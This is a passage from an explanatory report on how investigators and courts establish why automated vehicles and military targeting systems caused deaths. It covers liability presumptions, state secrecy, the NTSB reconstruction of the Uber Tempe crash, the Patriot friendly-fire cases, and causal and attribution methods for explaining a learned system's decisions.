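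In the taxi case, the woman would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A witness who saw the taxi keep its speed might be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from existing evidence, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The company can't refuse merely because the evidence contains a trade secret, which is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The court can instead limit who reads the documents or attends the hearings.

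If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the taxi was defective. The court must also presume this if the claimant shows that the taxi did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. According to the directive's recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging fails to meet such a requirement.

The company might also disclose everything and still be unable to explain the label "roadside object". Article 10(4) covers this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the woman shows that the taxi was probably defective, the court must presume that it was. It can presume the causal link in the same way. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even why it makes her case hard to prove. Her case looks strong, because the taxi detected her more than a second before it needed to brake. The company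 can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence.

Under these rules, she may receive compensation without learning why the taxi hit her. A company that valued its secrets highly enough could refuse to disclose them, accept the presumption and pay. The rule on refusal also applies only to evidence the company still has. If the recorder has overwritten the images, she may have to rely on the rule about logging instead.

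The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a taxi already carrying passengers by then stays under the 1985 rules, which contain none of these presumptions. The new rules also cover cars that a company runs itself and never sells, because "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use.

Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Several seemed likely to be late. In mid-2026 the law firm Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. National drafts already differed on how much a defendant must disclose (Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Sweden's draft, for example, includes the presumptions but leaves disclosure to existing Swedish law (CMS, *Transposition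 Time*). If a state is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time to clarify how the rules work (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

### Who can see the record of a strike

The families of the people in the ambulance are unlikely to reach a dispute about trade secrets, because the government can classify the munition's record first. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows American officials to classify information about military plans, weapons systems or operations if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They have good reason to classify some of the record, because an enemy could use it to disguise trucks from the network.

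The order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. But the department that carried out the strike usually makes the first decision about classification, and courts seldom overrule it. Classified records are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. In an April 2026 case about export controls, listed in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a judge accepted the exemption after the agency identified specific harms, such as revealing the targets of foreign intelligence. An armed force could probably describe similar harms for most strikes.

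| Who, outside the chain of command | What they can usually see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Most of the record | They work for the same department |
| Legislators on defence committees | Classified briefings and some documents | They can't usually publish what they learn |
| Judges | Documents that the government submits privately | Someone must first bring a case that survives |
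| The ICRC | What the force shares in confidential talks | It doesn't normally publish |
| UN inquiries, journalists and families | What the force releases, leaks, and evidence from the site | They can't compel the force to release anything |

### State secrets and immunity

If the families sued in an American court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the Air Force's investigation report. The Court held that the head of a department may claim the privilege after considering the matter personally, and that a judge should accept the claim if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The Court upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the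 report.

The Air Force later declassified the report, and one victim's daughter found it in 2000. It described maintenance failures, and critics say it contained nothing worth keeping secret. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, partly because information about the aircraft might have been sensitive in 1953. When the privilege applies, the court excludes the evidence, and it dismisses the suit if the parties can't argue the case without that evidence.

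British courts can hold closed hearings under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The judge sees the secret evidence, and a security-cleared lawyer represents the claimants' interests but can't freely discuss the evidence with them. The judge may therefore understand why an autonomous weapon attacked, while the families who brought the claim never find out.

Many suits end before anyone has to invoke secrecy. The United States allows some claims for negligence by its employees, but not claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in time of war. Its soldiers can't sue it for injuries connected with their service. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor also isn't liable for a design defect in equipment it made for the government if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about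 and the government didn't.

Courts have also protected companies that supplied equipment used in combat. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and several companies involved in making Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because they arose from combat, so the case never reached a trial on whether the system's design had contributed to the shooting. Courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends, particularly when a contractor doesn't follow its instructions.

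### What military inquiries publish

The public usually gets a press statement or a short summary, and sometimes a redacted report. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military published a redacted version of its investigation. The military attributed the attack to human errors, procedural mistakes and equipment failures. The charity had asked for an independent international inquiry, but neither the American nor the Afghan government agreed to one.

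In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and briefed journalists, but the full review remained classified. The New York Times later sued and obtained video of the strike and parts of an earlier investigation.

The same newspaper used requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. It found in 2021 that the military had published only a handful of them. The assessments rarely documented attempts to identify root causes, so releasing such files would still leave families without an explanation. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates some car crashes, normally publishes its findings and much of the factual record behind them.

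### When a missing explanation counts against its holder

The lack of an explanation can increase a manufacturer's risk of losing in court after a car crash, but it usually protects a military force after a strike, because the victims' families can't make the force produce the record or answer a claim. There are exceptions in both cases.

Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that electronic data lost by a company was unfavourable to it only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the data. An honest mistake, which is how Tesla described its error in the Benavides case, wouldn't be enough. A company can also settle on confidential terms, and the explanation may then never become public. Prosecutors who charge a company with a crime have to prove their case without a presumption of defect.

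In military cases, secrecy can hinder the government's own prosecution. If the officer who launched the munition faced a court-martial and needed classified records for a defence, the government might have to disclose them in some form or see the judge dismiss the charges. Withholding the records would then help the officer, and the families may get neither an explanation nor a conviction.

Political pressure can also lead to disclosure. A Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians in 2015. The Netherlands acknowledged its role only in 2019, after journalists exposed it, and the government then appointed an independent commission. In 2025 the defence ministry said it had found video of the strike that it had believed lost. Diplomatic pressure can bring compensation without an admission of fault. After Iran took the *Vincennes* case to the International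 Court of Justice, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims.

The EU's new liability directive could become another exception. It defines a product as any movable item, including software, and unlike the AI Act it does not expressly exclude military goods. If a European company had made the munition, the families might try to sue the company and ask for its test records. They would have to show that European law applied to a death abroad and persuade a court to override the army's interest in secrecy. Nobody has yet tried this under the directive.

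The European Court of Human Rights comes closest to the civil approach, because it can draw inferences against a state that withholds information only that state has. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, although Russia had stopped taking part in the proceedings. It is uncertain whether families could use that approach after a single strike abroad. In 2001 the court rejected a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were outside the jurisdiction of the states that bombed it.

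## Reconstructing what happened

Once investigators have the record, they turn it into a timeline and look for points at which things could have gone differently. The order of work is much the same for a car and a missile battery:

1. Choose one clock, usually with the moment of impact as zero, and convert every timestamp to it.
2. Line up the logs, and compare them wherever two devices measured the same thing.
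3. List what the system detected, how it classified this, and what it did at each moment.
4. Add what the people involved saw, knew and did.
5. Mark each moment at which a person or the machine could have acted otherwise, and estimate whether this would have changed the outcome.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber was using the car to test its automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that doesn't assign blame, took 20 months to report. The measurements below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

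Investigators timed each event by how long before the impact it happened. Uber's log and the Volvo's factory-fitted modules had both recorded the car's motion, and the two records matched. But only Uber's log showed how the system had labelled objects and predicted their movement, so investigators couldn't check that information against a second device. A camera facing the operator showed where she was looking.

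| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's label for the woman | Path it predicted for her | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Staying still | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Staying still | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and the left lane | Car plans to slow for a right turn |
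| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Car detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second; operator looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Car sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
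| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but repeatedly failed to predict her path. Software needs at least two positions to calculate an object's direction, but Uber's engineers had designed the system to ignore an object's earlier positions whenever it relabeled the object. Each time it relabeled the woman, it treated her as something that had just appeared. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither assumption led it to predict that she would be in the car's path.

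The right label might not have been enough either. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

The car slowed from 43.8 to 40.5 mph between 1.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact because of a right turn it had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator with only the speed readings could easily have mistaken this for a weak attempt to brake for the woman it hit.

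### How much did the one-second delay matter?

Uber had limited the system's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking, the system suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

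If the danger remained after that second, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits, not just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, 0.2 seconds before hitting her, it therefore sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually.

Judging by the NTSB's figures, removing the delay alone would probably have done little to prevent her death. At the permitted rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. It would probably still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

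The limits themselves mattered more. Police tests showed that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 68 feet to stop from 43.2 mph, and it was about 73 feet away when it detected the emergency. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might not quite have stopped in time, but it would have been going much more slowly. Keeping the woman's earlier positions would probably have helped most, because the system could have started to slow down seconds earlier.

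### What the operator and the company could have done

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. Records from a video service showed that her account streamed a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

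An attentive driver could probably have seen the woman sooner than the video from the car's forward-facing camera suggests. In the video, she appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the video showed. A police officer driving the same car saw a colleague, who was standing in for the woman in similar dark clothes, from 637 feet away.

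The investigators also didn't assume that a person would have noticed her as early as the radar did. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still on a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That seems to leave a generous margin, since after 1.9 seconds the car would still have been nearly 120 feet away and needed only about 70 feet to stop.

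Uber had other chances to prevent the crash well before the last six seconds. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, the company had started sending out cars with one operator instead of two. It had cameras that could catch operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The agency criticised the discarded positions and the suppressed braking elsewhere in its report, but left both out of its statement of probable cause.

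### Testing the alternatives

Counterfactual replay can test an alternative by running the recorded situation again with one thing changed. Volvo did something similar for its emergency braking system, simulating 20 variations in how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

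Uber simulated the crash using software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The newer version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had made several changes by then, such as storing an object's earlier positions and removing the one-second delay, so the simulation doesn't show which change would have saved her.

Volvo had a reason to show that its product worked, and Uber to show that it had fixed the problem, so a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, is a useful check. Thatcham drove the same model of Volvo towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car's standard system either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

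### What the modular design revealed

Because Uber's software was modular, investigators could see in its log that it discarded the woman's tracking history each time it gave her a new label. They could then ask Uber's engineers about that rule, and the engineers could change it.

If Uber had used a single network trained end to end, the log of sensor data and driving commands would have shown investigators that the car didn't brake for the pedestrian. They might not have known whether the network had failed to detect her, mistaken her for something else or misjudged her path. They might not even have known whether the car was slowing for the turn or for a person. Engineers could add outputs that report detected objects, but they would have to show that the network's driving depended on those outputs.

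Even with the modular log, the NTSB did not explain why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. It wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not considered people crossing away from crosswalks. That explains why the system mispredicted her path, but not obviously why it mislabelled her. Elsewhere the NTSB said only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Its investigators could fully explain the rules engineers had written, but they treated the classifier's errors as a known weakness to guard against.

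The investigators also depended on Uber's help. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber provided a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings. An NTSB investigator chaired the three-member group that worked on this part of the inquiry. The other members were Uber's chief of staff for automated driving and a senior adviser from Volvo. Outsiders would have struggled to interpret the log without the people who designed the system, but Uber's involvement means that the account of the labels rests mainly on data and explanations from the company under investigation.

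### A pedal reading in Texas

A few simple measurements can sometimes answer the main question. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a person inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police he had been using the car's self-driving software. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that he said he had passed out while using Autopilot.

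The driver was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, rather than Autopilot. According to the NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Security camera footage independently confirmed its path.

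The pedal position, the speed and the status of the system showed that the driver, not the software, had made the car accelerate. Investigators could establish this from a crash recorder and a control log, without explaining a neural network. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had given the same account on social media about three weeks earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Tesla had an interest in the answer, so it mattered that a public agency reached the same conclusion.

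The reading doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have pressed it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it. Investigators might also ask whether the car should have accepted that command as it approached the end of a residential street. The NTSB was still investigating and had not yet determined a probable cause, so The Next Web's summary goes too far in stating that the agency found the driver, not the software, had caused the crash.

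### The Tornado and the Patriot

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by flight path and other characteristics. Much of the system's operation was automatic at the time, but crews could still decide whether to engage.

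The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The date of the loss depends on the time zone, because the missile hit at 23:48 on 22 March by the time the RAF used and at 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The system sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet.

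Working backwards, the RAF board found several points at which the outcome could have been different:

- The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered types from all over the world. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the attack.
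- Nobody had loaded the codes for another, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and knew less about other aircraft in the area.
- If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

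The effect of the missing unencrypted codes is less clear than the other points, because the Tornado's IFF equipment might not have answered either challenge if it had lost all power. The board still thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's equipment and found that the crew had followed procedures. The RAF board agreed about the procedures but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how its crews used it. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the British summary to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

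The two accounts are compatible if they explain different things. The broken equipment helps to explain why Patriot attacked this aircraft rather than the others returning to Kuwait, but not why the software classified an aircraft that failed to reply as a missile. Repairing every Tornado would leave that weakness in place, and Patriot could attack the next aircraft with a broken transponder.

### The F/A-18 and the wider inquiry

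The public knows less about the F/A-18. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of how people work with Patriot, writes that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all made the same mistake, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Their agreement means little if all three sites relied on the same data or software, and the published findings don't establish how independent their judgements were.

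The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, examined both incidents as part of a review of Patriot's performance. It wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", but it identified three broad shortcomings: IFF worked very poorly, the air-defence systems did not share enough information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

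That mattered because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software mistook only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. It would have produced about nine false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so a missile symbol would have had an even chance of being a friendly aircraft. Software can therefore identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be a poor basis for firing. Hawley measures errors as a share of engagements instead, and reports that two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

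Hawley also traces the causes back long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. The crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". An inquiry that examined only the final minute would have missed these causes, just as it would have missed Uber's decision to remove the second operator.

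The Defense Science Board published a short summary, but its full report is classified, and so are the American board of inquiry reports that Hawley quotes. The British summary describes the missile criteria as too broad but doesn't give their values. None of these public documents contains a moment-by-moment record of the radar tracks, the software's classifications and the operators' actions, so outsiders can't reconstruct either attack the way the NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash.

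### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children, and that Maven, an AI-enabled decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Humans reportedly made the decisions to attack.

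The Pentagon had released no findings about the strike by 26 November, and seems to have released none by early December. The available explanations come from press reports citing US officials, who blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations may be right, but nobody has published the records needed to check them.

The companies have said little that would help an outsider decide. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is weaker than evidence that the software worked properly, particularly while the records remain secret. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't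 know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Even if a human did make the final decision, his statement doesn't establish what information that person had.

A proper timeline might have to begin years before the strike. If the intelligence was out of date, investigators would need to know when someone last checked what the building was, and whether anyone later recorded that it was a school. They would then need to know whether Maven proposed or ranked the target, what images and dates it displayed, who received any warnings, and how long the person who approved the attack spent on it.

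If Maven showed an old image with its date clearly marked, and an officer approved the strike without asking for a newer one, the inquiry would have to examine the officer's judgement and workload. If Maven didn't show the image's age, the design of the software would matter much more. If planners chose the school without using Maven, an explanation of the software would be irrelevant. The public evidence doesn't establish which of these happened.

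### How the inquiries compare

| Case | Who investigated | Access to data | Time taken | Public account of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Independent agency, with Uber and Volvo taking part | Detailed log and playback from Uber, partly checked against other sources | 20 months | Labels, predictions and braking rules, but not why the labels were wrong |
| Katy | The same agency, with Tesla taking part | Data from the car and security footage | 26 days to a preliminary report | Pedal position, speed and system status |
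| Tornado | The victims' own air force | Aircraft recorder, wreckage, witnesses and some US technical data | 12 months, plus 2 to publish | Broad criteria and missing IFF reply, without the detailed track |
| Both Patriot shootdowns | Committee advising the US defense secretary | Military and industry briefings; often too little data | 10 months, plus about 7 to publish a summary | General weaknesses in the system |
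| Minab | The Pentagon | Not public | No findings published after almost nine months | None |

The NTSB was the most independent of these investigators, because it neither operated nor bought the machines it examined. The Defense Science Board's task force included retired officers and employees of defence companies, and had an adviser from the Army office responsible for Patriot. Such people understand the system well but may be reluctant to criticise it. The RAF board belonged to the victims' service, which may have made it less critical of British mistakes, but it had no obvious reason to protect an American missile system.

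Investigators who had good access to data didn't always get it quickly. British policy was to finish such inquiries within 14 weeks, but the RAF board's took a year. The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* gives two reasons for the delay: a study of the Tornado's IFF equipment, and difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format, even though the board praised the US Army's cooperation. The committee also found that in another friendly-fire case from the same war, officials spent much of the 20 months before publication trying to persuade the United States to declassify its report.

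How quickly investigators found answers depended mostly on what they were asking. They could establish within weeks that the Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator, but examining Uber's classifications and safety practices took far longer. It would be unfair to expect a complete account of Minab as quickly as a reading of pedal data. A military force could still publish preliminary basic facts, such as whether the software had proposed the target and how old the intelligence was, while a longer investigation continued.

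The Tornado crew's families probably learned as much as they did because the crew served in an allied air force, whose investigators could question American witnesses and obtain American data. Families in Minab have no investigators with that access. Iranian officials can examine the site and interview survivors, but they can't compel the United States to disclose what Maven displayed or what the people using it decided.

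## Finding out why a learned system decided as it did

A timeline can show that a car failed to brake when braking would have helped. To find out why, investigators have to change something and see whether the outcome changes. They can change the scene, a line of code or the activity inside a neural network. The hardest cases are those in which no single change affects the outcome.

### One thing changed at a time

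Lawyers use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Counterfactual replay applies this test to a machine.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead, and can brake at 7 metres a second squared. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/14, or about 28.6 metres. If the software takes half a second to react, the car covers 10 metres before it brakes and stops with 1.4 metres to spare. If the software takes a full second, the car has 20 metres left to brake and hits the pedestrian at √(20² − 2 × 7 × 20), or about 11 metres a second (39 km/h).

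The car could still have stopped in time with a delay of up to about 0.57 seconds, so the one-second delay is a but-for cause of the collision. The car's speed is also a but-for cause, because at 17 metres per second it would have stopped in time despite the delay. The but-for test doesn't rank these causes, and its result depends on how investigators describe the outcome. Braking at 9 metres per second squared would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 6 metres per second. Weak braking might therefore be a but-for cause of her death but not of the collision.

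This calculation assumes that the pedestrian stands still. Replays of real recordings have a similar limit, because once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have seen. An open-loop replay, in which the software's outputs don't affect its later inputs, can show whether the software would have ordered braking at a particular frame. To find out whether the pedestrian would have survived, investigators need a simulator that generates the rest of the scene, including a guess about how she would have moved.

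In the invented taxi case, investigators could edit the umbrella out of the recorded images, or brighten them, and run the perception module again. If each change alone produced the label "pedestrian", the umbrella and the dusk would both be but-for causes of the error. But the network might be responding to traces of the editing, so the result would be more convincing if several editing methods produced it.

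### When repairing either sensor changes nothing

Now suppose that a car brakes only if its camera and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, both detect an object. Both miss the pedestrian. Repairing only one sensor would not make the car brake, because the other would still miss the pedestrian. By the but-for test, neither failure caused the collision, so each sensor's supplier could blame the other and avoid responsibility. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a driver who is texting collides with one who runs a red light. The collision would have happened even without the texting.

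The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for cases like these. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version with three conditions. One or more facts are an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if those facts had been different. In checking this, investigators may hold any other facts as they actually were.
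3. No smaller selection of those facts meets the first two conditions.

The camera's failure doesn't meet the second condition by itself, but the two failures together do, so the pair is the cause and each failure is "part of a cause". Under earlier versions of the definition, investigators could also suppose that the lidar had worked. The camera's failure would then make a difference, so each failure counts as a cause by itself under those versions.

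Halpern sees an advantage in how the newer version separates cases that the older ones treat alike. If the car had needed only one sensor to confirm an object, repairing either sensor would have been enough, and each failure would be a full cause. He also says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

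Holding facts fixed also helps when a second possible cause never took effect. Suppose the software crashed and sent no braking command, but a worn brake line would have burst under hard braking anyway. Under the but-for test, the software crash isn't a cause, because the car wouldn't have stopped in either case. But the line didn't burst. If investigators hold that fact fixed and imagine that the software sent the command, the car stops, so the software crash is a cause. The worn line isn't a cause, because without a braking command, a sound line would have made no difference.

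These answers depend on which facts investigators put in the model. For example, someone chose the rule that both sensors must agree. Changing that rule alone would not have helped, since both sensors missed the pedestrian, but changing it and repairing one sensor would have. Investigators will therefore find that the rule was part of a cause only if they include it in the model. The definition can also name an additional cause that seems counter-intuitive when several agents act in sequence, as *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows with an example.

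### Dividing a failure into shares

Calling each sensor "part of a cause" doesn't say how large a part. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an outcome among its contributors. The share of contributor *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, S is any group of them that leaves out *i*, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what it achieves. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before *i* when everyone joins in random order. The second bracket is the difference *i* makes by joining S.

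For the two sensors, let v(S) be 1 if the car brakes once engineers have repaired the sensors in S, and 0 if it doesn't. Repairing the camera makes the car brake only if the lidar has already been repaired. Each order of repair has a weight of one half, so the camera's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. The lidar's share is also one half.

If the inquiry counts the agreement rule as a third thing that engineers could have changed, any two of the three changes are enough, and each share falls to one third. The camera's share therefore depends partly on which candidates the inquiry lists. It also doesn't measure blame, because the maker may have known for years that the camera failed at dusk, while nobody could have foreseen the fault in the lidar.

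The calculation grows quickly, because 20 contributors form about a million groups. Software usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied Halpern and Pearl's ideas to crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. For each of 32 crashes, they looked for the smallest group of obstacles that would still produce the crash with all the others removed. To get sensible answers, they had to consider only obstacles that the car's sensor had observed before the crash, and to require that the car hit the same obstacle as in the original crash, since otherwise they would be explaining a different one.

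With 15 obstacles on the track, the typical explanation contained three. Trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. Another method estimates each obstacle's "degree of responsibility", which is one divided by the size of the smallest group of obstacles that had to be there for the crash to happen. With 200 runs set aside for those estimates, it found equally small explanations in a median of 399 runs. On tracks with six or nine obstacles, however, it took more runs than trying every combination.

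A real street contains far more than 15 objects that might matter, and the method needs a simulator that can run the same scene hundreds of times. An investigator using it would learn which three obstacles led the car to crash, but not what in the network made it steer that way.

### Which parts of the image mattered

To study the network itself, investigators can start with an attribution map. To make one, software takes a trained network, one input and one of its outputs, such as the score for "pedestrian", and returns a number for each part of the input. People usually view these numbers as a heatmap over the image.

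*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the ways to calculate these maps. Some methods hide or alter part of the image and measure how far the score moves. Others calculate how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients, a common method, adds up those sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one. Shapley values can also produce a map, by treating patches of the image as the contributors. The survey's examples show that different methods can highlight different parts of the same input, so an investigator should choose the method before seeing the results, or report the results of several methods.

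*TuringPAI* (2026) used Integrated Gradients to map which parts of seven camera views influenced a driving model's planned path. In a daytime left turn, the maps for two versions of the model highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison relies on visual inspection of selected scenes, and a bright patch over a pedestrian doesn't show that the model distinguished her from a signpost. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) is more ambitious. It derives statistics from maps over several cameras and studies how those statistics relate to the risk of a bad plan.

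Recent evidence from target recognition is more troubling. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from radar echoes. Researchers have long tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of these images showing ten types of military vehicle. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), earlier researchers found that attribution maps for most MSTAR vehicle types highlighted the surrounding ground, and that a network trained on the ground alone did better than chance.

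The 2026 paper tested this directly on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle. With the vehicle removed from the image, recognition was still correct 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 equally common types. When the test images came from a different kind of scene, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. A large model pretrained on radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

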